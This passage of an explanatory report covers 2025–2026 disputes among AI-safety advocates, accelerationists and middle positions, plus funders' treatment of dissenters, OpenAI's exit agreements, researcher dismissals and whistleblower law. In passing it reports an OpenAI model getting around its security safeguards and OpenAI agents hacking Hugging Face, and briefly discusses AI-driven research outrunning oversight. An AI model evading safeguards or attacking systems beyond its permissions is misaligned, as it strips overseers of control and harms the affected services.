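Dean Ball condemned the designation, but others took the government's side. In an 80,000 Hours episode recorded that month, Wiblin (2026) answered several of them. Marc Andreessen had mocked people who used to want government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more oversight, replied that someone can let a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

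Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons must expect the state to control it or try to destroy it. Wiblin accepted that governments might behave this way, but said that was no reason to approve. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, objected that elected leaders, not company executives, should set the rules for the armed forces. Wiblin conceded that this could justify ending the contract, but said it did not justify punishing the company. He noted that the Pentagon had since accepted termination terms from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

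A commenter on the EA Forum agreed with part of this but worried about something else. The commenter knew nobody in the community who had sided with the government, but had seen many members become increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic because its opponent was so clearly in the wrong. An attack from one camp can evidently make the other more forgiving of the target. In the line example, the camp at 9 would have widened its tolerance from 3 points to 4 while the fight lasted.

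### The statement and the training delay

By November much of that sympathy had gone. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They included Nate Soares, Holly Elmore and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded e/acc, and Émile Torres, who criticises both camps. *AISN #86* reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

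The wording allowed people to sign for opposite reasons. The signatories accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, which is pause campaigners' main concern, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which was Sacks's complaint. The Center for AI Safety's own charges came much more from the safety side. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which accelerationists would presumably welcome.

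More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and Jacob Coxon was among the speakers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. He did not say how many. Their view does not necessarily mean Anthropic is careless, because whichever company is furthest ahead could be the most likely to cause a catastrophe even if it were also the most careful. Anthropic answered that it remained true to its vision and was creating a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

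On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

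In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued while the large training run waited. But someone who wants a halt cares about how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he didn't believe the company really wanted to slow down. He later signed the November statement.

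Accelerationists had little reason to resent a delay that slowed only Anthropic, whose shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They had more reason to dislike Amodei's requests to Congress. He wanted the government to block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, a much stronger measure than the transparency law of 2025. Supporters of a pause also had something to reject, because he wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

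By then, OpenAI also held a middle position. It had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around its security safeguards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

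The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They reject both the hope that superintelligence will soon save humanity and the fear that it will soon destroy it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but took decades to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rebuild themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Similarly, a much better AI model could appear overnight and still take years to change how a hospital works, which would give people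 time to learn how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies.

Safety advocates at the AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. The main disagreement is over what happens if AI takes over AI research. Invention might then speed up so much that slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection, since a system could become dangerous inside the company that built it before other organizations started using it.

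Accelerationists seem to have objected much less, although the essay gives them reason to. Anyone who promises investors that AI will transform the economy within five years should be unhappy to hear that it will take decades. One explanation is that most people who pass for AI optimists are sceptical that superintelligence is coming and treat AI as the technology industry's latest product, as Yglesias (2024) argued in *What the AI debate is really about*. Narayanan and Kapoor would be telling such people something they already believed. Even the founders of Mechanize expected full automation to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose most of the restrictions that accelerationists oppose.

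Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard their view as a compromise. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their essay and *AI 2027*, and hard to understand either view while committed to the other. Someone who takes a middle position still has to say whether AI research will outrun human institutions, and it isn't obvious how that could happen only partway.

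They nevertheless agreed with their opponents on a good deal. In November 2025 they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that could do practically everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported audits and transparency, and wanted governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI.

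None of them had to pretend to be persuaded, and the two groups agreed far more on policy than on forecasts. The article shows that safety advocates can work with people who doubt their predictions. But Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists, and working with people who want AI developed as fast as possible is harder.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different middle position in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. In his essay "My techno-optimism", he agreed that technology had mostly been very good for people but thought superintelligent AI could be an exception. He proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and air filters against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools that help readers spot false claims. He called this "d/acc",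 where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

His reasoning is partly political. He pointed out that Switzerland's mountains made it easy to defend, which helped its people govern themselves without a powerful central state. If defensive technology does the same for everyone else, people can survive dangerous inventions without handing control to a world government or a single AI company.

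An accelerationist can object that someone has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and may decide badly. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Buterin answers that the direction of technology matters and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead to the right one, so people have to choose it. This is a reasonable case for funding vaccines, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about technologies that serve both defense and attack.

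Safety advocates can object that defences take too long. Buterin addressed this objection in January 2025, accepting that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He suggested making AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none, so that nobody could use the system to favour their allies.

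That reply moves Buterin a long way towards the people who want a pause, and many accelerationists would reject it as the kind of central control he had warned against. He had tried to make d/acc acceptable to both sides from the start. He told e/acc supporters that it was a more selective version of their philosophy, and told effective altruists that it was a new name for an idea they already had, with more emphasis on democracy. Someone in the middle can sometimes get both camps to listen by describing the same view in each camp's language.

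### Why the middle draws criticism

The simplest explanation for these attacks is that middle positions are sometimes mistaken. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Anthropic says, building it quickly may be indefensible. If it isn't, some of the laws the company wants would be a waste. These criticisms start from opposite beliefs, but a company could still be wrong both to race and to lobby as it does.

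Being attacked from both sides is poor evidence that a position is right. Suppose positions fall on a line, with one camp at 1 and the best policy at 9. Someone at 5 is 4 points away from the best policy, and criticism from the camp at 1 doesn't bring them any closer. Moderates who are reassured by criticism from both camps are learning only where they stand relative to those camps.

Power explains more of the difference in tone. Anthropic had over 5,000 employees and was worth about $1 trillion in late November 2026, so its mistakes could affect everyone. Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin had no comparable company, and their critics mostly attacked their arguments. But power alone would make Google and OpenAI equally good targets. The November signatories said they chose Anthropic because it was the only one of the rivals to present itself as a safety company.

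This fits the idea that groups react most strongly to people who blur their boundaries. Adler's remark that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" was about who may speak for the group. Nobody needed to say the same of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had never claimed to speak for it. Boundaries can also matter for practical reasons, as Shapira's complaint shows. If politicians believe the danger is under control because of a company's reputation for safety, people who disagree have good reason to attack that reputation.

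Joe Carlsmith's case helps separate the two explanations. He blurred the boundary by joining Anthropic despite his objections to the risks it imposes, but he had little power over what it built. Apart from Elmore's insult, the response was mostly friendly. Blurring a boundary may therefore cause much more anger when the person or company doing it is powerful. This is a guess from a handful of cases. Anthropic's size and policies changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the timing of the split which change caused it.

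### People the line cannot place

Some people look moderate only because a single scale of concern about AI leaves out which risks they care about. Suppose one person rates the danger of extinction at 1 out of 10 and the harm AI does today at 9, while another rates both at 5. Both average 5, so the scale would put them at the same point, even though the first would support a strict law against biased hiring software and oppose spending on preventing extinction, and the second might be lukewarm about both.

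AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of automated systems, is closer to the first person. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise both people who praise AI as humanity's saviour and people who see it as an existential threat. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but think talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from discrimination, working conditions and the power of AI companies. They want more regulation than most accelerationists could accept, for reasons many people in the safety community consider secondary.

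A 2023 LessWrong post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, suggests that the debate has three sides: people worried about extinction, people worried about powerful people misusing AI, and optimists. The first two groups think that AI needs more regulation. The last two doubt that extinction is a pressing concern. The optimists and those worried about extinction agree that human-level AI may come soon. Any two groups can therefore be allies on one question and opponents on the next without anyone changing sides.

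A commenter on the post pointed out that three sides are still too few. Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both said in public that AI could be extremely dangerous, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make it safe. If people were ranked only by how much they fear AI, the two would be close together, even though Altman runs an AI company and Yudkowsky wants to shut such companies down. A commenter on another post, *An AI Realist Manifesto*, thought that most full-time safety researchers already held views between the public extremes, and that the media preferred to quote people at the extremes.

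Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn that sorting people into two groups can make a conflict worse, because members then meet fewer people who share only some of their views. Such people can be "surprising validators", who make one group's concerns believable to another. A researcher known for exposing biased algorithms who also warned about losing control of AI might persuade listeners who would ignore Yudkowsky. If both groups drive that researcher away, each loses someone who could have explained its concerns to the other.

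## How funders and employers respond

A researcher criticised by both camps can keep working as long as somebody pays them. In the public cases, safety funders have mostly kept paying people who disagree with them, although many people in the field expect otherwise. The harshest financial threat on record came from OpenAI. Until 2024, its exit documents let it cancel the shares of former staff who criticised it.

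### Epoch AI's grants

Epoch AI is the clearest test of how funders respond, because its director's views became controversial while its main funder stayed the same. In April 2025, three people from Epoch launched Mechanize, and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists what Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave before and after these events.

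| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
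| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The funder had probably decided on the April 2025 grant before the dispute began, so it is weaker evidence than its date suggests. The October 2026 grant came after everyone involved had had time to read the arguments, and it was almost as large as the previous eight combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn, also gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 that October.

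Coefficient Giving seems to want Epoch's data regardless of Sevilla's views. In late 2024 a member of its AI policy team wrote on the EA Forum that the funder had funded hundreds of people who rejected a fundamental premise of its work, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. The post cited Epoch's work as an example of the basic knowledge the team wanted to support. Epoch AI describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that many of its projects may speed up that progress. A count of data centres is equally useful to someone who puts p(doom) at 1% or 50%, so the grants to Epoch don't show that Coefficient Giving would fund an essay arguing for 1%.

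They also don't show what Epoch would have received if Sevilla had stayed worried. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to AI work in 2026. One forum commenter put Good Ventures' grants to all causes at about $600 million in 2024. When budgets grow that fast, a grantee could fall out of favour and still get more money than before.

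An individual with no institution is in a weaker position than Sevilla was. Epoch had years of published work, several other donors, and paying clients that included Google DeepMind and the British government. If Coefficient Giving had stopped funding Epoch, the field would have lost a widely used source of information, whereas a researcher on a one-year grant is much easier to replace.

### The warnings to Cremer and Kemp

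The best-known testimony on the other side comes from two scholars, Cremer and Kemp, who criticised the whole field of existential risk studies. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that its methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They objected mainly to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they thought built one group's moral values into the analysis of risk. They disagreed with the field about methods and about who should decide, but they did not argue that AI was safe, and even raised the possibility of not developing human-level AI.

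In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that she and Luke Kemp had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut them off from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer named none of these people and said she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. She also said that many readers had been respectful and helpful, and that some agreed with the paper but asked her not to name them.

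Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund critical work. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that such criticism would not count as a "black mark" in any funding decision. Someone from Open Philanthropy said that whoever gave the warning had not spoken for the organization. The head of EA Funds said the fund was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

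Another commenter attributed most of the hostility to the paper itself, which they thought covered too much and asserted claims it should have argued for. The commenter asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and argued that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose support. Others replied that funders should not make money depend on agreement. The commenter conceded that people who accept a field's assumptions have trouble telling a bad criticism from a good one that attacks those assumptions.

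The funders' assurances were specific and public, and the post does not mention any grant that Cremer or Kemp had lost. But the assurances came after publication, when retaliation would have been conspicuous. The warnings could also do harm even if they were wrong, because a doctoral student who believes a mentor's warning won't write the paper, and the funder then has no chance to show that the mentor was mistaken.

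Cremer later drew up a list of reforms for the movement's institutions. In January 2023 she published a critical essay in Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, in which she described disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions as "rather exhausting". The essay gave Kemp's affiliation as Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which suggests that he had kept his place in the field after the critique.

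### Why a few grantmakers raise the stakes

When a field has few funders, an ordinary rejection can end someone's work there even if nobody bears a grudge. Suppose each funder turns down 60% of good proposals because it lacks time or money. A good proposal then has a 40% chance of support if there is one funder, and about an 87% chance (1 − 0.6^4) if there are four that decide independently.

Suppose one funder honestly concludes that a dissenter's work is misguided and will always refuse it. The dissenter's chance of being funded falls from 87% to 78% if there are three other funders, and from 40% to zero if there are none.

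One of AI safety's many funders, Coefficient Giving, is far larger than most of the others. In 2026 it advertised for grantmakers who would each probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and fund dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. It was so short of staff that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. A proposal can therefore fail because nobody had time to investigate it. Coefficient Giving has also said that it turns down the vast majority of opportunities, and that most guesses about its reasons are wrong. It may well be right about that, but a dissenter who suspects they were rejected because of a grudge has no way to check.

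The main donor can also rule out some subjects. In late 2024 Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. It called the boundaries fuzzy and said critics had exaggerated them. Good Ventures still paid for work that engaged with Republicans, and Open Philanthropy recommended other right-of-centre projects to other donors. It said millions of dollars were available for such work, but too few projects were promising.

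One commenter thought this understated the problem, estimating that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Open Philanthropy denied this, particularly for AI policy. In October 2025 it announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

These limits could affect a safety researcher who changes sides by moving into conservative politics, where accelerationists gained influence in 2025. The researcher might lose access to the largest donor even though nobody at that donor objected to their views on AI.

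When Good Ventures left several smaller causes in 2024, Moskovitz explained that each area of funding took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found this harder to justify where he lacked conviction. He accepted a critic's account that his decisions had a chilling effect, but said he had not been aiming for one and promised to try to reduce it. Later that year a forum commenter said, as a guess, that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could make a grant less likely. Open Philanthropy itself has called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

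### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have offered money to anyone who could show them they were wrong about AI. The first was the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In September 2022 it published its estimates about AI and offered large prizes for analysis that moved them in either direction.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
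|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI ruins humanity's future, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard critique of its position, even if the fund did not change its estimates, and guaranteed at least six smaller awards. Because the fund would judge whether an entry had changed its mind, entrants had reason to worry that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might not admit a mistake. A separate panel of superforecasters could therefore award at least $200,000 to an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over.

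FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the contest was now very unlikely to pay anyone. The most generous offer to sceptics therefore ended before anyone could find out whether they would have won it.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest in 2023, partly so that people who had started essays for the original could still use them. It offered $225,000 in six prizes. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reported 135 entries. Quintin Pope shared the top tier with Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, whose entry argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. The two $37,500 prizes went to David Wheaton, for the essay on deceptive alignment, and Zach Freitas-Groff,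 who used classes of comparable events to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won $25,000 each.

Separately, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended. The larger grant is stronger evidence of tolerance than the essay prizes because it paid for three years of work by people whose results had challenged the funder. The essay contest paid less than $1,700 per entry on average, which was too little for anyone to plan a career around.

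Neither contest seems to have changed a funder's course. The 2023 judges' views did not move much. They had started far apart, with estimates from about 5% to 50% that human-level AI, if it arrived by 2070, would lead to catastrophe. Rewarding critics can be enough to draw complaints from a funder's own side. One worried reader was upset by the list of winners because it made Open Philanthropy look as if it had stopped treating AI as urgent.

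### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can threaten pay that an employee has already earned. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years. Once shares vest, the employee normally keeps them even after leaving.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to the passage Willison quoted, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called such a threat "egregious and unusual".

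Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which he called the provision embarrassing and said he had not known about it but should have. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature. Gizmodo took these as a sign that he had known, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known (Fortune, 2025).

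Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that banned him from criticizing the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), his equity was worth nearly $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he had been ready to lose, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

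The secrecy clause also distorted the evidence available to outsiders. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not have told whether they were content or had signed agreements not to criticise it. When people asked the safety researcher William Saunders why he had resigned that February, he answered "no comment", which could have meant several things.

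Other labs seem to have been less severe. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind's safety team did not appear to be under the kind of secrecy agreements he had seen at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had routinely put bans on criticism into severance agreements, but was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, who praised Google, still resigned before speaking freely.

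In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little new in their public claims. In the press coverage of the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have had nothing worse to report, or the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

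### Dismissals in 2026

OpenAI no longer threatens vested equity, but it can still dismiss people. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, point out that hardly anyone in such a dispute can prove it.

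Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been a point of contact for independent evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) criticised OpenAI for repeating its accusation without giving more evidence. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, wrote the article with Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner.

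OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals would be fair if true, and none of the three had announced a change of mind about the danger. But their colleagues may conclude that talking to outside safety groups is risky and become quieter, even if the dismissals were justified.

Some staff at AI companies still speak in public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns on AI policy. These employees either felt safe enough doing so or accepted the risk.

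### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, including a materially false statement by the company about how it manages catastrophic risks. If a danger breaks no law, the act protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and only if the danger threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and brief their boards every quarter on what staff report through it.

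The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also doesn't cover relatives. The Institute for Law & AI considers this omission a real deterrent in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, but the state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. San Francisco Public Press reported that bargaining with the industry in the weeks before the law passed had made it harder to qualify for protection.

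Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* states that SB 53 bars companies from using restrictive confidentiality agreements to stop staff from speaking publicly. However, the law's protection against retaliation covers reports to officials and to people inside the company with the power to act, so an employee who takes a warning to a newspaper is less clearly protected.

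Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold, protecting employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Congress had not passed either version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

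All these measures protect people who report a danger or an offence. They would do little for an employee of a safety nonprofit who said the danger was small, because that person would have nothing to report. A researcher who lives on grants usually has no employer, so a funder who refused to renew a grant over an opinion would not break a whistleblower law.
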